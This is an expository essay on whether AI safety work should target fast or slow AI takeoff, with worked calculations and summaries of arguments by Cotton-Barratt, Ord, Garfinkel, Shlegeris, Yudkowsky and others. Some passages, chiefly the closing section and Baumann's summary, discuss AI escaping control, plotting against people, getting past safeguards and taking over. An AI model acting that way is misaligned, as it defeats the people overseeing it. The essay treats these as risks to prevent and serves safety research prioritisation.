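# Scale, tractability and neglectedness estimates for fast and slow AI takeoff

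## Takeoff speed and the three factors

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Forecasts of how long it will last run from days to decades, and preparations that would suit a three-week takeoff may be of little use in a fifteen-year one. People who want the transition to go safely have limited money and few researchers, so they have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for fast and slow takeoffs. Many of them compare the two by scale, tractability and neglectedness, the factors effective altruists (people who try to work out where money or labour does the most good) use to rank problems of all sorts. Roughly, scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do, tractability is how far extra effort goes towards solving it, and neglectedness is how few people work on it.

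### How to measure a takeoff

In 2014 the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord described the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and an AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also allowed another end point, when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. They called a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades.

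According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate takeoff as one lasting months or years, and a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries. A six-month transition is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances far beyond human level once it reaches it, while the timeline is how long it will take to reach human level. Human-level AI could arrive in 2029 and need twenty years to go much further, or arrive in 2070 and do so in a month. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that she suspects many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI very soon but a very long wait before it transforms the physical world. She adds that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer timeline.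 The distinction matters for the arithmetic below because most of the explicit estimates of what safety work is worth compare early AI with late AI, and applying them to fast and slow takeoff needs a further argument.

"Human-level" and "far beyond" are both vague, so several people have looked for something easier to observe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano chose economic output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slow takeoff is more likely, and defined one as world output completing a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent now, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be far faster than anything in economic history.

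Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from the growth of computing power and better algorithms, instead measures it by what AI is able to do. He uses the time from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do 100 percent, whether or not anyone has yet put the AI to work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. Some people had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", which Davidson thinks is a misnomer because progress can be gradual and continuous and still be very fast. His measure ends at about the point where Cotton-Barratt and Ord's begins, so they would time only the final part of his forecast, which lasts less than a year.

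The same takeoff can be slow on one measure and fast on another. Suppose that AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2036, but that regulation, habit and the cost of reorganising firms keep nearly all of this AI out of use until 2035. World output grows by 4 percent a year, from 100 in 2030 to about 122 in 2035, and then doubles within a year. This takeoff is slow on Davidson's measure because it lasted six years, but fast on Christiano's test because output did not double over a four-year period before it doubled in one year.

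*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a smooth curve in which AI's part of the economy accelerates steadily but is too small to show in world output until AI is almost transformative. In a reply to the post, Christiano works out when this would happen. If AI output adds to human output and triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total starts when AI output equals human output. With human output set at 1, the total rises from 2 to 4 in that year. Four years before the doubling starts, AI output is only 1/81 of human output and the total is barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubles in those four years, ordinary growth in human output supplies the small remainder, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff counts as fast. At tenfold, the one-year doubling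 starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, so no four-year doubling can have come first.

Cotra prefers another measure, the speed of progress in physical technology, meaning how many years of progress at the old human pace occur in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months and, soon afterwards, technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical production of everything AI runs on, which takes longer but still only a matter of years.

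### The three ratios

The usual statement of the factors is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and the quantity it wants is the good done per extra person or dollar. Since that is hard to estimate in one go, it splits the quantity into three ratios. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes them out:

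- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability". Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is good done ÷ extra person or dollar.

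In an invented example, completely solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percent solved. A 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem. Fifty people work on it, so adding one person increases resources by 2 percent. That person does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people were already working on it, the same person would do 0.2 units.

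Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave the same decomposition in a talk, in terms of small changes. With V for value, s for the share of the problem solved and W for total work, it comes to:

dV/dW = (dV/ds) × (W × ds/dW) × (1/W)

Cotton-Barratt granted that this is mathematically trivial, since it only adds terms that cancel. But each piece is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The middle term is an elasticity, the share of a solution that comes from a given proportional increase in work. He prefers to call the last term "uncrowdedness", because people sometimes call an area neglected when they mean that it should get more resources, which is a conclusion of the analysis rather than an input.

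For some time, tractability was the vaguest of the three factors. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively and later redefined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. That might be 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and perhaps 1 percent where it is slow. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives the factor a mathematical meaning by deriving the expected benefit per dollar from a model in which the problem's difficulty is unknown.

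80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Anyone who counts only the harm from a fast takeoff when estimating scale must count only the work relevant to a fast takeoff when estimating neglectedness, not the whole field of AI safety. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that it has no general way to account for problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do now, which is a serious gap when comparing takeoff scenarios.

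### The version for scenarios

A takeoff scenario differs from a problem like malaria in that it may never happen, and in that most of the work on it may lie in the future. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model that deals with both. He built it for timelines, to compare AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that, but the algebra works for any pair of scenarios. With the value of success written in, it is:

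marginal value = probability of the scenario × value of success × tractability ÷ total work the scenario will receive

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work, given all the work that people will do anyway. The terms on the right are these:

- Probability is the chance that the scenario comes about at all, counted from today. It has to allow for the possibility that some other catastrophe comes first.
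- Value of success is how much better the future goes if people solve the safety problem in that scenario than if they fail. Cotton-Barratt has no such term, because he treats an averted catastrophe as worth the same in either scenario.
- Tractability is how much a given percentage increase in work raises the chance of success. It includes a discount for nearsightedness, the loss of usefulness in work that people do long before they know the problem's final form.
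- Total work is everything that goes into the problem before the solution has to be ready, past and future together. This is the term that replaces neglectedness, and it differs from a count of the people at work today.

The total work a scenario will receive is uncertain because some of it lies in the future. Cotton-Barratt notes that the right quantity to use is therefore the expected value of one over the total, not one over the expected total. If a scenario is equally likely to receive 10 units of work or 1,000, the expected total is 505, and one over that is about 0.002. The average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 0.05, which is about 25 times larger. A modest chance that hardly anyone will work on a scenario can account for most of the value of working on it now.

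Probability is a fourth term that the standard three-factor list does not show separately. Some authors include it in scale. 80,000 Hours, for instance, scores scale partly by how much solving the problem would reduce the risk of extinction, and for a danger that may never arise, that figure already includes the probability that it does. Probability can be included in scale or kept separate, but it should be counted only once. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a solution would cut the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points. The overall reduction is 6 points. Someone who enters those 6 points as scale and then multiplies by 20 percent again will undervalue the work by a factor of five. The term "leverage" helps avoid this mistake because it refers to the expected effect of one's work if the scenario occurs, before multiplying by the scenario's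 probability.

The formula also treats the probability of each scenario as fixed, so it applies to work that improves the outcome within a scenario, such as research on a safety technique. Work that makes a slow takeoff more likely changes that probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore think that assuming a fast takeoff is a mistake when choosing a broad strategy, though it may be reasonable for direct technical research. Much technical work will be of some use in either scenario, and its total value is the sum of its value in each. The degree to which work aimed at one scenario also helps in the other is called transfer.

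Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote their essay for the Global Priorities Project, which planned a fuller model along these lines. The project expected the best choice of work to depend partly on whether the first human-level AI would be rapidly superseded, a question close to that of takeoff speed.

### Logarithmic returns

Dividing by total work assumes that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt uses this as an approximation for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain.

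If each doubling of work adds 5 percentage points, going from 10 units to 20 takes 10 extra units to add those points, while going from 100 to 200 takes 100, so each extra unit achieves a tenth as much on average. A single extra unit adds about 0.69 points at a total of 10 and about 0.07 at a total of 100. In general, the value of a little more work is inversely proportional to the total already done. The curve describes only the middle of the range, since a probability cannot exceed 100 percent and the logarithm of zero work is minus infinity.

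Logarithmic returns also allow tractability and total work to be separate terms. In this example, a 1 percent increase in work adds about 0.07 points whether the field is small or large. Tractability therefore stays constant as the field grows, and crowding affects the estimate only through the division by total work.

Cotton-Barratt warns that his models depend heavily on the assumption that the marginal value of work is inversely proportional to the total work done. In a made-up example, a fast takeoff has a probability of 20 percent and receives 10 units of total work, while a slow takeoff has a probability of 80 percent and receives 100 units. The value of success and the tractability are the same for both. An extra unit of work aimed at the fast takeoff is then worth two and a half times as much, since 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 and 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.008. If returns diminish more slowly, so that marginal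 value is inversely proportional to the square root of total work, the figures become about 0.063 and 0.08, and an extra unit is worth more when aimed at the slow takeoff.

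## The case for working on fast takeoff first

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, advise safety researchers to aim their work at fast takeoffs. They argue that a fast takeoff leaves other people little time to join in, so the work researchers do beforehand is most of what the problem will ever receive. They do not claim that a fast takeoff is likely, and they would prefer a slow one. Other writers have argued that the dangers of a fast takeoff are greater and may be easier to reduce through research.

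### Less help from other people

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI safety would spread widely because the danger would look imminent. Public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and people could then do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as in all the years before. Their efforts could also be several times more valuable, because researchers would know far more about the kind of AI they had to make safe.

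If this argument's premises hold, its strength can be roughly calculated by taking "hundreds" as 200, "several" as 3, and all the work before takeoff as one unit. Total work is then one unit in a fast takeoff and the equivalent of 601 in a slow one, made up of the early unit and 200 later units that are each worth three. If returns are logarithmic, and if success is equally valuable and work equally tractable in both scenarios, a little extra early work does 601 times as much good in a fast takeoff. Working on fast takeoff is therefore better as long as its probability is above about 0.17 percent.

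The threshold rises quickly under less extreme assumptions. If a slow takeoff attracts only ten times the earlier work, and that work is still three times as useful, the threshold is about 3 percent. If it attracts 200 times the earlier work but marginal value falls with the square root of the total, the threshold is about 4 percent. With both changes, the threshold is about 15 percent, and someone who thinks a fast takeoff is very unlikely would no longer focus on it.

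The argument also depends on late work being a good substitute for early work. Some research has to be done in series because each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding people does little to speed it up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord grant that serial work has some benefits but think the quantity of extra work would probably outweigh them. They add that a slower takeoff would allow more of the late work to be done in series too.

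Steve Byrnes is less confident about this. In his answer to a 2021 forum question, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, he agrees that a takeoff lasting 100 years would be slow enough. He says ten years might be enough if somebody immediately discovers a straightforward solution, without drawbacks, to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He thinks it much more likely that people would need to work on alignment in advance. If he is right, early work is also valuable in a ten-year takeoff, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call slow, so focusing on a fast takeoff has less of an advantage.

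A commenter on the copy that Cotton-Barratt posted to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a fast takeoff is too improbable to justify focusing on it. The commenter thought the best target might be a takeoff lasting a few years, and suggested that people who start early could have an important first-mover advantage in shaping how society approaches a slow takeoff. Such an advantage would undermine the calculation above even if a fast takeoff were fairly likely. The calculation treats early researchers as a small part of a larger group that forms later, but if they set the direction of that group's work, their influence grows with its size. The reply was that the choice depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much leverage people have in it. A first-mover advantage would count as extra leverage in a slow takeoff.

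### Whether the argument depends on how hard alignment is

In February 2017 another commenter asked whether Cotton-Barratt and Ord's conclusion depends on how optimistic one is about solving alignment in fast and slow takeoffs. The commenter included a picture of a curve, and the exchange makes most sense if it was S-shaped. On such a curve, the chance of success barely rises with the first work, then climbs steeply, then levels off. A fast takeoff might receive too little work to get past the flat beginning. More work on it would then achieve almost nothing, while the same work could help a great deal in a slow takeoff that had reached the steep part.

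The reply accepted only a modest adjustment. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust, so people should give some weight to a wide range of difficulties. An S-shaped curve is then plausible if the horizontal axis shows work on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of work. In that case, extra work probably has more effect towards the left of the curve than in the middle. Believing in an S-shape on an ordinary scale would require a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding.

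How far this reply succeeds depends on how steep the curve is. One simple S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale is:

chance of success = Wᵏ ÷ (Wᵏ + 100ᵏ)

Here W is total work, k sets the steepness, and 100 units of work give an even chance of success. With k = 1, a 90 percent chance takes 81 times as much work as a 10 percent chance. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds about 1 percentage point, and going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.25, so extra work does more good when little has been done. With k = 2, a 90 percent chance takes only nine times as much work as a 10 percent chance. Going from 1 unit to 2 now adds 0.03 percentage points, and going from 100 to 101 adds 0.5, so extra work does about 17 times as much good at 100 units as at 1.

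The case for working on fast takeoff first therefore holds if people are very unsure how much work alignment needs, but not if they have good reason to think that it needs roughly a certain amount and that far less will be done if takeoff is fast.

### Problems that research can solve

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by considering tractability, though he does not advocate the fast-takeoff view. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he explained why he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling. One of his main doubts was about the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single, extremely capable AI emerges suddenly, without years of gradual progress across many systems.

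The tractability argument comes from Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion he held after the interview. Someone asked what his scepticism implied for priorities, given that some people claim to have more leverage over discontinuous scenarios. He answered that the more gradual AI progress is, the more political instability and "bad attractor states" matter relative to alignment failures. A bad attractor state is a harmful condition that is easy for the world to drift into and hard to leave.

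Garfinkel nevertheless thought alignment was probably the more tractable problem. To some extent, solving it is a matter of having enough researchers work hard on technical questions, and enough research would probably solve it, even if the amount needed is very large. Avoiding some bad attractor states might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and structural barriers that no amount of research could overcome may prevent people from building them.

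Garfinkel concluded that it is "at least plausible" that safety and governance researchers would do the most good by focusing on brain-in-a-box scenarios, even if these are relatively unlikely. They would still do some work that helps in several scenarios, and would have reasons to work on present-day problems to build skills and a reputation. But he had "some not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with the idea. He was comfortable recommending only that people do more to assess how tractable the different ways of influencing AI are, and how likely the risks beyond the classic one are.

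He contrasts sudden progress with gradual progress, which is slightly different from contrasting fast takeoff with slow takeoff, because gradual progress can also be fast. The argument applies best to fast takeoffs in which one system leaps ahead.

Garfinkel's argument also requires more than the claim that some amount of research would solve alignment. If alignment needs a thousand times more research than it will get, a 10 percent increase may solve very little of the problem, which would make its tractability low. Alignment research is also useful in gradual scenarios. If it is equally tractable there, the argument favours alignment research over institution-building, and it favours working on sudden scenarios only to the extent that misalignment makes up more of the danger in them.

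Elsewhere in the discussion he said that gradual progress gives developers more warning from minor failures and more chances to learn by trial and error. If this makes alignment research much more productive, tractability would be a reason to aim at gradual scenarios.

In the interview, Garfinkel doubted that anyone today can do much to steer an AI revolution, since people living long before the agricultural or industrial revolution could have done little to steer those. In the discussion, a questioner suggested that this comparison is weaker the faster takeoff is, because if the first AI with general human abilities became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have a huge effect on the future.

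Garfinkel agreed, explaining that when farming began, many separate communities were competing, so any practice that gave one of them an edge was almost bound to spread, even if people preferred their old way of life. Norms and institutions also drifted over time. Sudden and centralised progress in AI could put one political community far ahead of the others, and a world that relied heavily on AI might have more stable values and institutions. The group that controlled how the AI was designed and used could then have great influence over the long-run future. Safety researchers would share that influence only if the group used their work, and would otherwise have very little leverage in a fast takeoff.

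### Greater danger

Baumann (2017), in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, connects the speed of takeoff with the size of the risk. His question is whether altruists should work on AI by technical means, such as research on how to control it, or by non-technical ones, such as policy work and spreading altruistic values. He argues that predictions about AI bear on this choice through three intermediate variables:

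- Whether the control problem, which is how to make superintelligent AI act in accordance with human values, is of central importance.
- How much technical work other people will do anyway, adjusted for its quality.
- How certain people can be about how AI will develop.

Baumann thinks a hard takeoff, his term for a fast one, makes the control problem more important because it correlates with uncontrolled AI. Humans might also quickly be "out of the loop", which would make it harder to shape AI by non-technical means. If AI escapes control, human values will matter less, and efforts to spread better values will have been futile.

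In a soft takeoff, he expects governments and companies may devote large amounts of money and skilled time to safety. Failures of AI systems would become costly or dangerous, and customers or regulators would force the industry to prevent them. Technical work by a small number of altruists would then be worth less, except on questions that everyone else neglects, or if ordinary safety techniques stop working once AI passes a certain level of capability. In one line of his summary, he mistakenly calls technical work more promising if others will invest enough, but his argument clearly supports the opposite.

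He does not connect the third variable, certainty, with takeoff speed. Technical work requires a good enough model of what AI will look like, and someone who expects a fast takeoff may still have no idea what kind of system will produce it.

Baumann leans towards a soft takeoff and is mildly sceptical that technical work on control is the best way to shape AI. His essay supports working on control if a hard takeoff is likely. Arguing for work on fast takeoff first also requires showing that a fast takeoff is probable enough, or that the leverage in that scenario is high enough to make up for its low probability.

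Greater danger does not always mean greater leverage either. On the S-shaped curve above, a small percentage increase in work raises the chance of success in proportion to the chance of success times the chance of failure. If the chance of failure is 50 percent in a fast takeoff and 5 percent in a slow one, the products are 0.25 and 0.0475, so the same percentage increase in work achieves about five times as much in the fast takeoff. If the chance of failure in the fast takeoff is 99 percent, its product is only 0.0099, and the increase achieves nearly five times as much in the slow one. The argument from risk works only if a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one but not close to hopeless.

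### The same reasoning about timelines

A more recent version of this reasoning concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how fast it will advance afterwards. Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates. His median arrival date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, was 2038. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that he agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the probability that AI research would be fully automated at perhaps 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five.

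Greenblatt thinks short timelines offer more leverage partly because they are more neglected now. Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so it is easier to choose an approach that fits the circumstances. He expects people to think better about events that feel close. Short timelines are also riskier, and he thinks riskier scenarios offer more leverage for most kinds of work, though he notes this depends on his views about the risk and which work is best.

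He also expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and do little harm there, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. This difference can justify aiming at the less likely scenario. Suppose work aimed at short timelines is worth 10 if timelines are short and 6 if they are long, while work aimed at long timelines is worth 10 if they are long and 2 if they are short. Aiming at short timelines is then better whenever their probability is above one third. If both kinds of work transferred equally well, the probability would have to be above one half.

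Only some of this applies to takeoff speed. A fast takeoff in 2050 would happen in a world very different from today's, so the advantages of familiar circumstances and of thinking about near events would disappear. The arguments from neglectedness and risk do apply if Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and Baumann, are right about fast takeoffs.

Work on fast takeoff may also help if takeoff is slow. A safety technique that works without years of trial and error should still be useful to people who have those years, whereas a plan that depends on a decade of public debate is useless in a three-week takeoff. But urgency can also do harm. A company might build more powerful AI sooner on the grounds that a fast takeoff is coming and it should be in the lead. If takeoff would otherwise have been slow, that acceleration would be a major downside of the company's safety work.

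Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large part of the work should perhaps go towards making the future much better rather than preventing a catastrophe, and that such work may have more leverage if timelines are long. He does not currently accept either claim but is very uncertain about both.

High transfer also makes the choice between scenarios less important. One participant in Garfinkel's discussion guessed that tripling everyone's belief in the sudden emergence of powerful AI should change what people do by no more than 10 percent. Some work is beneficial either way, and people also have to weigh tractability, neglectedness and what they are personally good at. Garfinkel hoped for a larger effect because he thought sudden emergence was one of the main things estimates of AI risk depend on, but he had no concrete picture of how it would come about.

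Ord partly accepts the case for short timelines. He recommends putting somewhat more effort into them than their probability alone would warrant, and he strongly urges governments, civil society and academics to do more of this. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he favoured a balanced portfolio.

He suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that it is hard to know everything they are working on. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if timelines are short.

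This dispute matters because the case for working on a neglected scenario weakens as more people work on it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord already thought that the AI safety community was concentrating on fast takeoffs. In the earlier example, a fast takeoff receives 10 units of work and a slow one receives 100. If returns are logarithmic, the fast takeoff stops being the better target once it has received another 15 units.

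## The case for working on slow takeoff first

Work on fast takeoff also loses its advantage if a fast takeoff is unlikely enough, and several people who have thought about the question believe it is. There are three other independent arguments for working on slow takeoff. First, even if a slow takeoff attracts a lot of safety work, nearly all of it may miss the same few problems. Second, money may achieve more when there is time to spend it well. Third, a long transition may bring political dangers that alignment research does little to prevent.

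### How unlikely a fast takeoff has to be

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has succeeded the economist Robin Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. Hanson discussed his scepticism about hard takeoffs with Open Philanthropy (2016), a charitable funder, including how complex systems usually improve and how much advantage new innovations tend to give. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects many parts of society to adapt together as AI improves in small steps, and finds a takeoff of months or less "pretty improbable". Baumann describes his position as close to Tomasik's. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, thinks trends in computer hardware and economic growth are evidence against sudden change.

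These judgements are not all about the same thing. Christiano's test uses growth in output, while Tomasik's soft takeoff is as much about AI spreading through society as about how long the takeoff lasts. Some are also old. Hanson gave his in 2016, and Tomasik began his essay in 2014.

Probability is a sufficient reason to work on slow takeoff first only if a slow takeoff is many times more likely than a fast one. On the assumptions tried in the previous section, work on fast takeoff was better if the probability of a fast takeoff was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.17 to 15 percent. Even at the 15 percent threshold, a slow takeoff has to be nearly six times as likely as a fast one before work on it is better.

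Tomasik also argues that people learn more from studying likely scenarios. Unlike a detailed picture of something that probably won't happen, a good picture of how AI will probably develop helps with decisions about other technologies, international relations and moral values. Studying likely outcomes may even turn up better long shots than the ones people now have in mind. He thinks it is generally more important to improve estimates of what will happen than estimates of how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, he says medieval philosophers would have achieved more by asking whether God existed than by working out which acts of worship had the greatest value. This is a good argument for anyone who studies AI strategy while the basic picture is unsettled, but it is weaker for an engineer choosing between two safety techniques.

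Some gradual change may also come first even if a fast takeoff follows. The page *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Eric Drexler, who finds it "extremely implausible" that humanity will face high-level AI before some group of people has had AI powerful enough to be strategically decisive. He expects any fast takeoff to begin in a world already far along a slow one. Baumann adds that people can mainly hope to shape the first kind of advanced AI, because what happens afterwards is hard to predict or influence. Together, these points favour preparing for the gradual stage whatever comes next. However, if takeoff starts at human-level AI, much of Drexler's gradual stage happens before takeoff, and people preparing for either speed would give it attention.

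### Problems that later researchers will neglect

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered what early researchers should do if many more people will join them later. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he expected the people who already worry about the risk to do most of the work if takeoff is fast. They can then treat alignment like an ordinary technical field, finding an unsolved problem and trying to solve it.

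In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem appear first in AI too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies work on them because they want their products to work as intended. Early researchers are then in effect collaborating with a much larger group who will later be in charge of the powerful systems, and who may not be cautious enough or may fail to plan ahead. The early researchers should look for the parts of the problem that this group will neglect, which requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when.

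Shlegeris gave the examples of adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He had come to think that developers would use simple versions of both without prompting from safety researchers, because people used to asking AI questions would naturally ask it to help evaluate the next AI's answers. He therefore saw research on such techniques by Christiano and others as working out the limits of what people would do anyway. He was less sure that developers would push the techniques to those limits.

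This can make slow takeoff the better target even though it receives more work overall. In the earlier example, a slow takeoff had a probability of 80 percent, against 20 percent for a fast one, and received ten times as much work. Suppose that half of success depends on problems that cause no visible failures until late, and that these problems receive only 5 units of work in either scenario. An extra unit of work on them is worth 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.08 in the slow takeoff and 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.02 in the fast one, so it is four times as valuable in the slow takeoff. These problems are hard to identify in advance, however.

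One critic doubted that problems would become more obvious, because companies have an incentive to remove the faults that customers can see, and training an AI on people's approval of its answers teaches it to hide the rest. Shlegeris replied that people who use AI every day will notice when it is slightly misaligned, as many had with Facebook's news feed, which promoted whatever got clicks. The critic answered that Facebook had changed the feed because users were unhappy, and that fixing visible faults leaves only the ones nobody notices. If the critic is right, a slow takeoff would attract less useful work than Shlegeris expected, but his advice to look for neglected problems would be even more important.

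Another objection was that industrial safety work might be useless for more advanced systems. Developers could make a self-driving car behave well by adding a thousand separate patches, such as a small preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help align a more general AI. A third commenter thought that people who aren't particularly concerned about human extinction already do most alignment research, though this depends on what counts as alignment research. If they do, early researchers should look for neglected problems even if takeoff will be fast.

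Early work also has to remain useful long enough. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that better solutions would make most preparations for a slow takeoff obsolete. Tomasik thinks this overlooks how long early ideas can influence a debate, as images from the *Terminator* films still do in popular discussion of AI. Some mathematical results never go out of date, and he expects later discoveries to affect work on policy and philosophy less than technical work.

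In his answer to *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Byrnes gave another reason to start early. Researchers are pursuing several approaches to human-level AI, and some may be much safer than others. Funders may be able to favour a safer approach while a dangerous one still needs decades of work. But nobody can stop people from using and improving powerful code once it is freely available online.

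### Time to use money and AI labour

The value of extra resources also depends on whether there is time to use them. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor explore this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their conclusions are about timelines, but some of their reasons are about takeoff speed, because they expect AI that arrives later to take off more slowly. Software improvements feed back into AI progress faster than improvements in chip design or production, and AI will probably automate the faster processes first. And if each increase in intelligence is hard to achieve, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards.

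In a slower takeoff, institutions have more warning of each problem before they need a solution. They are also more likely to have a long period in which roughly human-level AI is under control and can help them understand and respond to events. MacAskill and Taylor think this AI labour could be a very scalable use of money. Human researchers are hard to find and take time to train, but once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford.

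Having longer before AI arrives also gives people more time to build organisations, train researchers and invest money. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, according to Forethought. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

Which scenario people should focus on to prevent AI takeover therefore depends on what they can contribute. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, mainly because there would be too few skilled people. Forethought recommends that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start work immediately should probably focus on earlier ones. MacAskill and Taylor place a higher value on success around 2035, but they think these people can reduce risk enough on short timelines to outweigh that difference.

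Only part of this carries over to takeoff speed. A fast takeoff in 2045 would leave two decades for building organisations but no long period of human-level AI labour. A slow takeoff starting in 2027 would provide that labour but leave little time to prepare for it. The point about AI labour most clearly favours slow takeoff, and it is a reason to save money for that period rather than spend it on research now. Vinding also favours building up money and a larger movement that people can direct once they are better informed.

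Governments and companies could also use AI labour, which would add to the total work done on the problem. Forethought grants that on longer timelines other institutions will devote more resources to preventing takeover, and that there will probably be fewer great opportunities to reduce the risk. An hour of research today would then matter less, unless it made later AI labour more useful, for example by helping people check research by an AI they do not fully trust.

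### Whether years with human-level AI would help

The value of such a period depends on whether people could use human-level AI to make far more powerful AI safe. Shlegeris argued about this in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), when they discussed MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* had claimed that once AI can compete with people in a narrow field, it very soon vastly outperforms them.

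Shlegeris objected that AI might match people at software engineering, AI research and all remote jobs for several years before it became wildly superhuman. AI's importance would be much more obvious in those years. People could use the AI for alignment research, study when it became misaligned and test ways to prevent this. They could also give it tasks they would not trust a superintelligence with. He still thought AI takeover was about 35 percent likely.

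Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the hardest step. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners can learn from their mistakes while it is small, but what they learn has to work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it took a day or a decade to grow up.

Shlegeris agreed that some risk was unavoidable but did not agree that failure was probable. AI may start to plot against people at a very different level of ability from the one at which it could defeat them. If it starts plotting much earlier, researchers can catch weak systems doing it and find out what stops it. If it starts much later, people will by then have had help from AI that is more capable than they are and not hostile.

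Yudkowsky then imagined that two dozen things change as AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but the last six surprise them and a third of their solutions fail, which he thought would be fatal. Another participant answered that well-designed solutions should back each other up. If six solutions each have an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance of survival is about 9 percent when all of them have to work and about 99.9 percent when any one is enough. Real failures would probably not be independent, since an AI that can get past one safeguard may be able to get past the others.

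In another exchange, Shlegeris said he understood Yudkowsky to think that humanity would fail even with a ten-year pause to work on aligning superintelligence using human-level AI. Someone replied that this was too strong, and that they expected Yudkowsky would still bet on failure but give humanity noticeably better odds. According to the reply, Yudkowsky doubts that researchers would do the work needed to keep AI under control for that long. He also thinks that alignment requires a kind of "technical philosophy" that AI companies are not pursuing, and that ten years is short for it even with AI's help.

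The replier was about 60 percent confident that alignment needs philosophical work of this kind, that AI could do only part of it, and that it would take a long time because its steps must be done one after another. The replier thought even a 15 percent chance of this would justify an indefinite pause. Shlegeris answered that if the chance were 15 percent, extra effort could easily be best used to improve the odds in the other 85 percent of cases.

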